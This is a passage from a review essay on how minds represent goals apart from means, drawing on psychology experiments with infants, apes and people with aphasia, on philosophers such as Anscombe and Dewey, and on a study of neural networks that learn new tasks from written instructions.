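| 3 | As in mode 2, and also when its activity changes moderately | 10.44 |
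| 4 | As in mode 3, and it grows new neurons when its activity changes a lot | 61.36 |

The network that could change its structure was clearly better at escaping from traps. But the two ordinary learning modes were weak comparisons, since they cleared fewer objects than a network that learned nothing. Each new neuron copied most of its connections from two existing neurons, but some of its outgoing connections went to randomly chosen neurons that control movement. This added randomness alone might have freed the organism, and the simulation didn't test that with any other mode. No mode first set a goal and then searched for a means, so the simulation compares a growing network with fixed ones and doesn't test whether goals and means are built together or separately.

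Nobody specified a goal for the organism, and Prudkov recognises that critics might say it had merely become good at walking through traps. He answers that when he moved an organism out of an area where it had been stuck for a long time, it sometimes went straight back. This happened only in mode 4, in about 10% of the runs that had lasted more than ten minutes and produced more than 1,500 goal neurons. He doesn't know how the organism found its way back.

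Returning to the same place from elsewhere looks like goal-directed behaviour, and it disappeared when Prudkov stopped the network from growing. But he also argues that escaping from traps must be goal-directed because it depends on the same mechanism. This doesn't follow, since one mechanism can produce both purposeful and aimless movement. A better test would be to change the effects of the organism's movements, as Kenton and colleagues recommend, and see whether it still returns. Prudkov calls the model "absolutely illustrative", meant only to show that someone could build such a system.

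In an earlier experiment, Prudkov and Rodina (2023) told human participants about the joint construction mechanism and instructed them to perform an action that violated it. Participants could violate it at two levels of the action, one of which the instructions made more explicit. The researchers predicted that people would violate the mechanism at only one level, because they would need some compliance between the levels to act at all. The participants did as predicted.

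The experiment did test the prediction, which would have failed if many participants had violated the mechanism at both levels. But the hypothesis might have survived that failure. Prudkov now says that the participants didn't really violate the mechanism even at one level, and that joint construction had special results in such unusual conditions. He could have said the same about violations at both levels. Someone who believes in separate construction could also have predicted the result, because people tend to follow the explicit part of an instruction and overlook the rest.

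### Planning with a simplified picture

A theory in which people start from a goal doesn't have to assume that they search through a million plans. Researchers who study "resource rationality" ask how a sensible person would plan, given that thinking takes time and effort. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues had people plan routes by clicking on places to reveal what each was worth, so that the clicks showed which possibilities they were considering. People searched differently in different environments, roughly as a sensible planner would if each step of thinking took effort, although they also departed from that ideal in systematic ways. Even someone who pruned crudely, keeping only the two most promising of the ten options at each of six steps, would have 2⁶ = 64 plans left instead of a million.

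Mark Ho and colleagues, also in 2022, studied how people simplify a problem before they plan. People who had to find their way through a maze paid attention to the obstacles that mattered for their route and were often hardly aware of the others. The researchers explain this by giving each simplified picture c of a problem a value,

V(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

where U(π_c) is how well the plan based on that picture would turn out, and C(c) is the cost of keeping the picture in mind.

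Suppose that, on the morning when the kitchen is worth 9.5 to the coffee drinker and the café is worth 7, thinking about each place subtracts 1 from the value she gets. If she thinks only about the kitchen, she gets 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If she also thinks about the café, she still goes to the kitchen but gets 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, so she does better if she doesn't think about the café at all.

This resembles Prudkov's hungry woman, who thinks of only a few shops. In both accounts, people act on a simple, partial picture of the situation. But in Ho's account the goal is present from the start, because U measures how well a plan serves it. This is an advantage because it explains why hunger makes a woman think of grocery shops and not hairdressers. A supporter of joint construction could reply that the formula doesn't explain how she finds the right picture. To calculate a picture's value, she would need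 to know how well the resulting plan would work, which is what she was trying to find out. Some fast process must supply a picture before she can plan with it, but that process could start from a goal.

Resource-rational theories can also explain why people plan badly. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2021), in *Resource-Rational Models of Human Goal Pursuit*, found that people pursuing goals in a complex, changing environment were much less efficient than an optimal agent. Models that allowed for limited attention and planning described their behaviour better than either a model of optimal pursuit or rules of thumb that weren't resource-rational. Inefficient thinking therefore doesn't favour the view that the mind builds goals and means together.

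### Choosing a goal and carrying it out

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that people may use one mental procedure to choose a goal and another to pursue it. They distinguish a goal from the actions that would achieve it. In one family of theories, named after Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, a person first compares possible goals, then commits to one, stops comparing, and works to achieve it.

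Holton and colleagues describe a general finding that people readily change how they pursue a goal but resist changing the goal itself. In their example, a man has decided to make lasagne, but his usual shop has run out of pasta sheets. He may drive across town to another shop without ever considering a different recipe. In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals either before or after learning what each would require. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice after learning this, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

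Choosing a goal and pursuing it may also involve different amounts of planning. In an experiment by Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris, people tended to choose goals by repeating choices that had worked out well, but to plan how to reach them. The man might choose a recipe by a cook whose dishes have turned out well before, and then work out a new route to the shops. He would plan for only one goal, so he wouldn't need a large search. Feher da Silva and Hare's warning about misunderstood tasks may apply to this experiment too.

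Reinforcement learning researchers combine something like a goal and a means in what they call an "option". An option consists of the situations in which a routine can start, the policy it follows and the states in which it ends. Holton and colleagues suggest treating the end states as the goal and the policy as the means. But the policy is often fixed, and an agent limited to fixed options couldn't work out new ways to reach a goal it had already chosen, as Cushman and Morris's participants did.

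If the mind always builds a goal and a means as one unit, losing the means should make people reconsider the goal, and the man in the shop should be about as ready to change the recipe as to change shops. Prudkov could answer that the lasagne belongs to an upper level, which stays in place while the man constructs a new goal and means below it. To make this testable, Prudkov would have to say in advance which level an event will disturb. Experimenters could then change only the goal, only the means, or both, and measure how long people take to adjust. If the two form a unit, people should take about as long to adjust to a change in one as to a change in both.

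### When a means becomes part of the goal

Even if people start with separate goals and means, they can come to fuse the two. Kruglanski, Ayelet Fishbach and colleagues argued in 2018 that people find an activity rewarding in itself to the extent that they have fused it with its goal. They expect more fusion when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when the goal soon follows the activity, and when neither is linked to many other activities or goals. In experiments Kaitlin Woolley and Fishbach published that year, people who received a bonus sooner found the task itself more motivating than people who received it later.

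So if the coffee drinker walks to the café every morning, and drinks coffee only there, the walk may come to feel like part of the treat. She might then be disappointed if someone brought a cup to her door. But fusion comes in degrees and develops with experience, so it can't explain how people put together an action they have never tried. The idea of fusion also presupposes that a person can tell the activity from the goal before they fuse, and Prudkov would deny that the coffee drinker's mind ever constructed them separately.

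Holton and colleagues borrow a related example from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once they are playing, they want to win. Winning began as a subgoal, but during the game they want it for its own sake. This may be useful, because players can aim at the net but can't easily work out which pass would do most for their health. Wanting to win can also lead them to keep playing when the game is no longer good for their health or friendships.

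Effort can also change how much people want an outcome. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) had participants choose between money and an item that came with different amounts of stair-climbing. In their model, effort can lower an outcome's value, raise it, or do some of each, depending on the person and the situation. If climbing 35 floors makes a woman value the view from the top more, then the view's utility depends on how she got there, and we can't give it one fixed utility and subtract an amount for the effort of climbing. This counts against the strictest version of the claim that the mind builds goals and means separately, but she may still have wanted to see the view before she considered how to get there.

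### Deliberating about ends

Several philosophers have disputed Aristotle's remark, or the usual reading of it, arguing that thinking about means can change or settle an end. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argued that we can't judge an end sensibly without considering what it takes to reach it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners find that they like the taste, and from then on people build houses and burn them down whenever they want pork. Anyone who considered the loss of a house would either find another way to cook pork or stop wanting it so much.

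Aurel Kolnai went further in "Deliberation Is of Ends". When we choose between two means to the same end, we usually compare how each would affect other things we care about. If the coffee drinker hesitates between the café and the kitchen, she may be weighing company against saving money. A planner with one fixed goal and set weights for company and money could make the same choice, but someone first has to decide those weights, and Kolnai thought that deliberation includes this decision.

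David Wiggins objected in the 1970s to the usual translation of a Greek phrase in Aristotle as "means". The phrase is closer to "the things towards the end", and it can also cover what would count as achieving the end. Someone who wants a pleasant evening has to decide what would make an evening pleasant before she can look for a way to have one. Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He described how people make a vague end more specific, for instance by adding where, when or how they will pursue it. He argued that they can do this rationally by making their ends fit together better.

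Suppose a woman wants a quieter life. She thinks of moving to the country, finds that she would have to drive two hours a day, and decides that what she wanted was fewer meetings. She learned what her goal should be by looking for a means. A model that fixes a utility function at the start leaves out this part of her thinking, unless it treats "a quieter life" as a hint about a function she has yet to work out.

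In *Reaching Into the Unknown*, Gozli and Dolcini (2018) discuss a similar case, in which people explore to discover new goals. They argue that such people still have a goal while exploring, because goals form a hierarchy. Someone wandering around an unfamiliar town may have no destination but still have the higher-level goal of finding out what is there.

These arguments support Prudkov in one respect, since they show that the means a person considers can help determine her goal. But the process they describe is at least partly conscious and can take years. The woman also wanted a quieter life before she had thought of any way to get one, and she still wanted it after she rejected the country. She could do this only because her goal, though vague, did not depend on a particular means.

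## Can a goal be represented apart from its means without language?

The woman who wanted a quieter life had a phrase for that goal, which may have helped her keep it while she rejected a means. To find out whether people need language for this, psychologists have studied infants who can't yet talk, other animals, and adults who have lost language through brain damage.

Representing a goal apart from its means involves at least three abilities. One is recognising a goal across different movements, as when a child sees that the coffee drinker wants coffee whether she goes to the kitchen or the café. Another is switching means, as the coffee drinker does when she finds the tin empty and goes to the café instead. The third is adopting a new goal without knowing any means to it, as she would if she decided to grow her own coffee with no idea how. An animal could have one of these abilities and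 lack the others, so we have to look for each separately.

### Reaching for a toy

In 1998 Amanda Woodward published an experiment on whether infants see a reach as aimed at a particular object. Infants watched an arm reach for one of two toys on a small stage repeatedly, until they grew bored and looked away sooner. The toys then swapped places, and the hand either followed its old path to the other toy or took a new path to the original toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy, which suggests that they cared more about the change of toy than the change of path. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy. Six-month-olds also distinguished hands from objects in this way, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker response to the hand.

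Woodward compared a new toy on an old path with an old toy on a new path, so infants who liked to watch a familiar path would have given the same result. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of toy and location. Their looking time depended mainly on whether the hand took the familiar path, whichever toy it grasped. Woodward's result is therefore less secure than its fame suggests, although a liking for familiar paths can't easily explain why her infants treated a hand differently from an object.

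Infants also do badly when they have to predict a reach. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward reported that when a hand stopped halfway, 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy it had grasped before, even though the toy had been moved. But when Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants’ perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to replicate this effect in two laboratories, with 144 and 104 participants, infants in every experiment looked to where the hand or other agent had gone before. This need not contradict Woodward's original finding. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* explains that looking times measure how infants respond after an event has met or violated their expectations. An infant might be unable to predict a reach but still find it odd once she has seen it.

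Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tested 117 three-month-olds, who are too young to reach for things themselves. In the first experiment, an actor always reached for the same toy in the same place, so her goal could have been the toy or the place. After the toys swapped places, infants looked for 22.00 seconds on average if she reached for the other toy and 22.02 seconds if she reached to the other place. Other infants saw her reach for one toy wherever it was, or to one place whatever was there, and then treated that toy or place as her goal.

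A liking for familiar paths can't explain both results. When the actor's movements were passive, the infants did not react to a change in the feature that had stayed the same, which suggests that merely noticing such a change doesn't explain the results either. Woo and colleagues conclude that young infants see a reach as having some goal without assuming what it is. If so, infants can represent that someone has a goal before they know what kind of goal such movements usually serve.

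### Expecting a new means

Woodward's infants saw either the goal or the means change while the other stayed the same. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), tested whether infants expect an agent to use a means they have never seen it use. In their cartoon, a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new. In a control condition, the barrier had stood behind the small circle, so the jump had never been necessary. These infants looked equally long at both events, perhaps because the unnecessary jumps had given them no expectation about how the circle would move.

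Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, explains this by what he and Gergely Csibra call the teleological stance. Infants assume that an action is the most efficient one available for reaching a goal state within the constraints of the situation. Given any two of the action, the goal state and the constraints, they can work out the third. For example, 12-month-olds saw the circle jump while a screen hid the place where a barrier might be. Unlike nine-month-olds, they looked longer if the experimenters removed the screen and there was no barrier, which suggests that they had inferred one.

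The theory doesn't require infants to know anything about minds. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), Gergely and Csibra argue that children apply the same principle of efficiency to beliefs and desires only later. This makes goal recognition easier to explain in a creature without language, but also a smaller achievement, because an infant who represents "the small circle ends up touching the large one" needn't think that the small circle wants anything.

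Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, combined 15 papers on such experiments, with 1,020 infants between 3 and 15 months old. Infants looked longer at inefficient actions by 0.43 standard deviations on average, but showed no reliable difference in the control conditions. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and agents. They compared two effects in the same 1,899 infants:

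| What the infants saw | Extra looking | Effect in standard deviations | Tended to be larger with |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected event instead of an expected one | 2.1 seconds | 0.29 | Younger infants |
| An event that looked new but was expected | 1.7 seconds | 0.24 | More thorough habituation |

Since age and habituation predicted different effects, infants' interest in unexpected events is probably not just a response to visual novelty. One of two tests for publication bias suggested that studies with weak results were missing, so the true effect of unexpected events may be smaller than estimated.

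These expectations may have little to do with planning. Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, suggests that people identify some goals through something more like perception than reasoning. He cites a study in which three-month-olds adjusted their posture, perhaps within a tenth of a second, when an adult moved to pick them up. If he is right, an infant could recognise a goal in someone else's movements long before she could reason about how to reach her own goals.

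### Copying what someone meant to do

Imitation gives better evidence, because the infant has to act. In Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 experiment, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with each of several toys, such as pull apart a small dumbbell when his hands kept slipping off the ends. Given the toys, the children produced the intended result about as often as children who had seen him succeed, and much more often than children who had seen neither. In a second experiment, children were about six times as likely to pull the dumbbell apart after watching a person fail as after watching a mechanical device make similar movements.

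According to Sirois and colleagues, later studies found the same pattern when an orangutan puppet replaced the adult, and in 15-month-olds but not 12-month-olds. The children may not have needed to infer what the adult intended. In 2002 Huang, Heyes and Charman reported that children did about as well when they had only seen the relevant parts of the toys placed close together. Someone who sees a loop held next to a hook might hang it up without thinking about anyone's intention. This explanation works less well for the dumbbell, where the children had to do something they had never seen happen. But 18-month-olds already understand many words, so the experiment can't show what children could do without language.

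In the head-touch study, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had slightly younger children, aged 14 months, watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, and others while she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own heads, compared with 21% of the second. The researchers proposed that infants who saw her hands free assumed she had a good reason to use her head, while the others saw that she had no choice and used their own hands, which were free.

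Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, thought that the blanket had distracted the infants. They gave infants five minutes to get used to seeing the adult wrapped in it. The Max-Planck-Gesellschaft reported that about 70% then copied the head touch, although her hands were occupied. If infants were reasoning about her constraints, a longer look at the blanket should, if anything, have made them copy less. Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed instead that infants need their hands on the table for support when they lean forward, so they can match the adult's movement to their own only if her hands are on the table too.

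Neither explanation covers all the evidence. In a 2006 study by Schwier and colleagues, twelve-month-olds watched a toy dog enter its house by the chimney. They copied this more often if the door had been open than if it had been locked. The infants had no blanket to distract them and did not have to lean.

Some infants lit the lamp by hand, although they had seen an adult light it only with a head touch. For the separation of goals from means, this matters more than why other infants copied the head touch. Gergely and colleagues point out that infants could use their hands automatically, if remembering the light brings to mind the action they associate most strongly with touching things. An infant would then need to remember the result separately from the adult's movement, but she wouldn't need to compare possible means.

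### Apes and other people's goals

Apes can recognise at least some goals without acquiring a language. In 2004, Josep Call and colleagues had a human offer food to chimpanzees through a hole in a transparent panel. On some trials he was unwilling to hand it over and, for instance, held it out and then teasingly pulled it back. On others he was willing but unable, for instance because he kept dropping it or the hole was blocked. The chimpanzees got no food in either case, but they reacted more and left the testing area sooner when he was unwilling. According to Sirois and colleagues, infants distinguish an unwilling adult from an unable one from nine months.

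Critics such as Daniel Povinelli argue that chimpanzees might use rules about behaviour without understanding what a person wants. A chimpanzee may have learned, for example, that food seldom follows when a person pulls his hand back. The chimpanzees saw several kinds of unwilling and unable behaviour, so one such rule wouldn't be enough, but a chimpanzee who has lived among people could have learned several. This explanation is less likely for capuchin monkeys, which in a later experiment responded differently to an unwilling person and an unable one, but not when inanimate objects moved the food in similar ways.

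Kano and Call (2014) gave 22 apes the kind of test that Cannon and Woodward gave infants. When a human hand stopped halfway between two objects that had changed places, the apes looked ahead to the object it had grasped before. When a mechanical claw did the same, they made no clear prediction. The result needs repeating in other laboratories, as the infant result did, because it would be odd if apes could do this and human infants could not. Similar expectations may not be limited to primates. Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026), in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, report that dogs expect things that seem alive to pursue goals.

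### Switching to another means

Devaluation experiments show that rats can act for an outcome, but these experiments change how much the rat wants the food and leave the means alone. To study whether animals can switch means, we have to change the means while they still want the same outcome. In 1930 Donald Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze and then put in a floor so that they could wade. They made few mistakes, although they had to use different movements. Apes can change their technique more thoroughly. In a study by Manrique, Völter and Call (2013), apes worked out how to get food from an apparatus. When the experimenters made that method useless, many of the apes found another.

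An animal that changes its means doesn't necessarily represent a goal. Okasha describes a traditional view on which a goal-directed system has plasticity, meaning it can reach the same end by different routes, and persistence, meaning it keeps going despite disturbances. The system that regulates the water in a person's blood has both properties but doesn't represent a goal. An ape who has lost one method of getting food might likewise try things at random until something works. But if she tries only actions that could plausibly bring the food nearer, knowledge of the goal is probably guiding her. It would be even stronger evidence if she immediately switched to a suitable method she had never used for that food.

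Human infants have trouble using one object to get another. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports that when a toy is out of reach on a blanket, infants who are strong enough to pull the blanket often don't, although that is the only way to get the toy. Younger infants also have trouble understanding such actions in others. When an actor opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that she wants the toy, but younger infants don't.

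Infants get better at separating goals from means as they begin to learn words, but that doesn't mean words are responsible, since their memory and control of their movements also improve. Adele Diamond attributed some of their failures to difficulty resisting a direct reach for the toy. Apes manage without words, which supports that sort of explanation.

### Adults who have lost their language

Strokes and other damage to the left side of the brain can cause aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak or understand language. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who could not put sentences together and had great difficulty understanding them. He could still work out the likely cause of an event and arrange pictures into a sensible story. He also did well on false-belief tests, in which he had to recognise that someone who had not seen inside a container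 would be wrong about its contents. This required him to keep what the other person thought apart from what he knew.

In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported on three men with severe grammatical difficulties who could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. Evelina Fedorenko and Varley concluded in a 2016 review that people with almost no language left can solve logic problems, think about other people's thoughts and find their way around. Finding one's way around often means taking another street when the usual one is closed, so these people can presumably switch means to a goal.

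Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) use such cases in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Their argument has three parts. First, people can lose language and still think, and the brain areas that process language are largely inactive when healthy people do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Second, some people have fairly good language but serious difficulty reasoning, so language isn't sufficient for thought. Third, languages seem to have been shaped to make communication easy. For instance, frequent words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together in a sentence.

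The fact that language is good for communication has little bearing on goals, since it may also help people think. The evidence from aphasia matters more, but it is mixed. In 2005 Juliana Baldo and colleagues gave people with damage to the left side of the brain a card-sorting test in which the correct rule changes without warning. Those with worse language did worse on the test. Healthy people also did worse when they had to keep repeating a word, which interferes with talking to oneself. Brain damage often affects more than language, so the first result could have other causes, but the second suggests that inner speech helps people drop a rule that no longer works. Inner speech can help without being necessary, and many people with aphasia do well on other tests of reasoning.

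These adults with aphasia had all used language for decades before they lost it. They may have used words to learn how to think about other people's beliefs or plan several steps ahead, and kept these skills after losing language. Studying them can therefore show whether adults need language while planning, but not whether they could have learned to plan without it.

### A goal with no means in view

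A baby who cries for a toy on a high shelf already wants something she can't get by herself. But she can see the toy, and crying has often worked before. A person who decides to grow her own coffee has chosen an outcome she has never experienced, and may have to keep it in mind for months before she learns how to achieve it. Goals like this are much harder to find in creatures without language.

Nicholas Mulcahy and Call's 2006 study of saving tools comes closest. Five bonobos and five orangutans first learned to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. Then, in a room with suitable and unsuitable tools, they could see the food but not get at it. After a few minutes they had to leave, and a keeper removed everything they had left behind. An hour later they could return and use the apparatus. To get the food, they had to take a suitable tool with them and bring it back, which they did more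 often than expected by chance. Two also did so after 14 hours. Apes could also succeed when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing a tool.

Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes kept the tool only because they associated it with food. They ran a version with no apparatus, in which apes got food for bringing the tool back. The apes did worse, which they shouldn't have done if the association was all that mattered. Thomas Suddendorf objected that the apes may have wanted the food all along and so didn't have to imagine wanting it later. A 2007 experiment with scrub-jays by Correia, Dickinson and Clayton bears on this objection. They fed the birds their fill of one food, let them hide some food for later, and gave them their fill of the other food before they could recover what they had hidden. The birds came to hide the food they would want later, even though they had just eaten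 their fill of it.

So some animals can prepare for a goal they can't reach yet, and possibly for one they don't have yet. But the apes had learned to get the food and to use the tool in the same training, and the jays already knew how to hide food. Neither experiment required an animal to take up a new goal and then look for a means. Both results therefore fit Prudkov's view that other animals have goals and means that come in pairs.

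The aphasia studies don't fill this gap either, because the experimenter usually sets the goal, such as putting the pictures in order. Researchers could instead investigate whether people with severe aphasia take up new ambitions after their illness began and work out how to achieve them. I expect some do, but that wouldn't show whether they could have done so without ever having learned a language.

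This evidence suggests that people don't need language to recognise a goal or to switch from one means to another. Apes do both to some degree, infants begin to recognise goals before they can speak, and adults can keep both abilities after losing most of their language. There is no comparable evidence that anyone who has never had a language can adopt a distant, unfamiliar goal before they have any means of reaching it.

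## What does language add to the separation of goals from means?

The phrase "grow coffee" names an outcome without specifying a method. It might help a woman who has decided to grow her own coffee keep that goal in mind while she looks for a method. Or she might be able to do this without the phrase, and need it only to tell other people what she wants.

### Verbs and purpose clauses

The linguists Beth Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav argue that verbs for actions tend to name either a result or a manner, but not both. "Clean" is a result verb. Someone who has cleaned a table has made it clean, whether she used a cloth or a hose. "Wipe" is a manner verb. It describes a movement across a surface, so she can wipe a table and leave it dirty. Some verbs name both, such as "electrocute", which means to injure or kill with electricity.

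Someone who knows verbs for outcomes and verbs for methods can mention either without the other. Learning these verbs might teach a child to distinguish outcomes from methods, but languages may have both kinds of verb because people could already make the distinction. The three-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study worked out whether someone was reaching for a toy or to a place long before they knew any verbs.

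A result verb such as "wake" doesn't show that anybody wanted the result. A woman who slams a door may wake the baby without meaning to. English can mark the result as intended with a purpose clause, as in "she slammed the door in order to wake the baby". A purpose clause can be true even if the action fails. "She went to the café in order to get coffee" is still true if the café was shut. Speakers can also put one purpose clause inside another. "She went to the cash machine to get cash to buy coffee" expresses in one sentence the chain of subgoals that means-ends analysis would work out step by step.

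Stating a goal can also change what people count as a result. Mathis and Papafragou, in *Agents' goals affect construal of event endpoints*, had 43 students read sentences about what people wanted to do. For example, Jesse might want to eat an orange at breakfast or only need it for a garnish. The students then saw a picture of a partly peeled orange and answered the question "Did she peel the orange?" They were more likely to say yes if the partial result was enough for the goal, as a little peel is enough for a garnish. Other students had judged the actions in such pictures to be about 27% complete on average. The goal still made a difference in a later experiment in which the orange was mostly peeled.

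So even "peel" doesn't name one fixed physical state, because readers take into account what the peeling was for. Mathis and Papafragou stated the goals in words so they could change them without changing the picture. People might make the same adjustment if they worked out Jesse's goal by watching her prepare a drink. The experiments show that people combine an agent's goal with what they see, but they don't show that people need language to do so.

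### Anscombe's man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described how a series of "why?" questions can order descriptions of one action from means to goal. In her example, a man is pumping water into a house, and he knows that someone has poisoned the water at its source. We ask him why he is moving his arm up and down, then ask "why?" about each answer.

| What he is doing | His answer to "why?" |
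|---|---|
| Moving his arm up and down | To work the pump |
| Working the pump | To fill the water supply |
| Filling the water supply | To poison the people in the house |

The coffee drinker went to the cash machine before going to the café, but the man at the pump does everything at once, because in these circumstances moving his arm is a way of poisoning the people. Filling the water supply is the goal of his pumping and also his means of poisoning them. So whether a description names a goal or a means depends on which other description we compare it with.

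We could ask him once more why he wants to poison them. In Anscombe's story, the people in the house lead a murderous regime, and he hopes that better people will replace them. She treats this answer differently because it gives a further goal. He isn't already putting better people in power while he pumps, and whether they gain power depends on what others do after the poison has worked.

The questions also show which effects of an action are not goals. If we ask the man why he is making the pump click and he says he hadn't noticed the noise, then the noise has no place in the order. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but doesn't care, because pumping is his job and he only wants his pay. His arm moves the same way and the same people die, but poisoning them is not his goal.

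We could tell these two men apart without questioning them if their employer offered them their pay for a day off. The man who wanted his wages would presumably go home, and the poisoner would stay. Asking them is quicker, as long as they answer truthfully, and it works when nobody can arrange a test. Anscombe thought a creature could have a goal without being able to answer questions about it. She allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it can't express one. On her view, the questions reveal an order already present in the action.

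### Pointing at the smaller amount

Symbols can change which action an animal chooses, as well as describe the action. In *Responses to quantity* (Boysen and Berntson, 1995), a chimpanzee chose between two dishes of sweets. The dish she pointed at went to another chimpanzee and she got the remaining one, so she had to point at the smaller amount to get the larger. Neither of the two animals learned to do this consistently, and both usually pointed at the larger amount. But when the experimenters replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, the chooser immediately picked the smaller numeral and got the larger reward.

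Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found the same immediate change in all their animals. If the chimpanzees had not understood how pointing affected what they got, they would have had to learn it by trial and error with the numerals, and the change would have been slower. They had apparently learned it already but couldn't act on it with the sweets in front of them.

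Boysen and Berntson's explanation is that the larger amount is so attractive that it interferes with the choice, while a numeral stands for an amount without being attractive itself. In a later study that supports this, Berntson and others gave five experienced chimpanzees a choice between arrays of large and small candies. The animals generally pointed at the array with more candy overall, and the size of the individual candies influenced them more than the number did. This suggests that the problem was appetite rather than poor counting.

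In 2005 Stephanie Carlson and colleagues tried a version of the task with young children, who had to point at two sweets to receive five. Three-year-olds found this harder than four-year-olds did. The researchers then gave other three-year-olds stand-ins for the sweets. Some saw one stone for each sweet, some saw a few dots and many dots, and some saw pictures of a mouse and an elephant. The children tended to do better the less the stand-ins resembled the sweets. The benefit may come from having something other than a sweet to point at, since none of the stand-ins were number words.

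In all these experiments, the goal and the means conflict in an unusual way, because the animal has to point away from the dish of sweets it wants in order to get it. When the sweets are in view, the animal finds it hard to want them without pointing at them. A symbol helps because it lets the animal point at one thing while wanting another.

Some animals can also solve this problem without symbols. In *Brown Lemurs (Eulemur fulvus) Can Master the Qualitative Version* (Glady, Genty and Roeder, 2012), four lemurs chose between equal amounts of two foods and received the one they hadn't chosen. Two of them learned to do this and applied it to new pairs of foods. One could also do it with different amounts of the same food. Four lemurs are a small sample, but one success is enough to show that symbols aren't necessary. Vlamings et al. (2006) describe a similar task in which Japanese macaques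 chose between one raisin and four. The macaques first made the chimpanzees' mistake, but learned to choose the single raisin once choosing four got them nothing.

The numerals also don't show what a full language would add. Boysen's chimpanzees had no grammar, and *Primate Numerical Competence* describes chimpanzees as acquiring number symbols through human teaching in captivity. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson specify that the animals who benefited from the numerals had been trained this way. A symbol detached from any particular sweet makes it easier to act on a means. But the chimpanzees seem to have known which means would work, so the symbol only removed an obstacle to using that knowledge.

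### Learning a task from one sentence

People can often perform a new task correctly on the first attempt after one sentence of instruction. Michael Cole, Patryk Laurent and Andrea Stocco reviewed research on this ability in 2013 under the name "rapid instructed task learning". In one design Cole has used, each task combines three rules: what to judge about two words, how to compare the judgements, and which finger to press. For example, a participant might have to press with her left index finger if both words name something sweet. With four rules of each kind, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. After practising only a few, people can usually do the others straight away.

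A monkey may need weeks or months to learn one comparable task. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) say this is partly because experimenters can communicate with animals only by giving or withholding rewards. To investigate how a sentence could replace so much practice, they trained artificial neural networks on 50 simple tasks. In one task, a network received two signals and had to respond in the direction of the stronger one, and in another, in the direction of the weaker one. A language model turned a written instruction into 64 numbers, which the network received along with the signals. Training used 15 wordings of each task's instruction, so the network couldn't rely on one particular sentence.

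The researchers trained each network on 45 of the tasks and then tested it on the five it had not seen. They compared several ways of telling the network which task it was doing.

| What the network received | Correct on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| The words in the instruction, ignoring their order | 64% |
| The instruction, processed by a large version of GPT-2 | 68% |
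| The instruction, processed by the larger SBERT model | 83% |
| A hand-made code listing the task's components | 88% |

An arbitrary code gives no information about a new task, but a network with such a code can still get 39% right because the tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for a signal before responding. SBERT did better than GPT-2 because it was trained to represent the meanings of whole sentences, whereas GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word. Both models are old and small by current standards, so we can infer little about newer language models from this comparison.

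Riveland and Pouget found that the successful networks arranged tasks by their components. Suppose the network has never had to choose the weaker signal in the first of two input channels, but has practised three related tasks. The new task then has a place that one can work out from the others:

(weaker, first) = (weaker, second) − (stronger, second) + (stronger, first).

For example, we can write 0 for "weaker" and 1 for "stronger", and 0 for the first channel and 1 for the second. The right-hand side is then (0, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 0), which is the code for choosing the weaker signal in the first channel. The network doesn't perform this sum, but if the instructions and the network's own activity are arranged in this way, a new instruction leads to a suitable combination of skills it has already practised.

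The network with the larger SBERT model got 82% right on this task without any practice. The one with the large GPT-2 got only 6%, and its activity did not separate "weaker" from "stronger". When the researchers gave networks the instruction for the wrong task, performance fell most in the best ones, which shows that they were using the instructions. When the researchers withheld several related tasks together, the two SBERT networks got 71% and 72%, about the same as a network with the hand-made code.

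Sentences were also a good way to pass on what a network had learned. After one network had worked out a task from feedback alone, Riveland and Pouget had it generate an instruction for a second network. A second network that had practised all the tasks got 93% right with the instruction, but only 31% when it received the first network's internal code for the task instead. The two networks had the same design but had learned different connection strengths, so the second could make little use of the first's code. People's brains presumably differ at least as much, but a speaker and a listener can both interpret a sentence.

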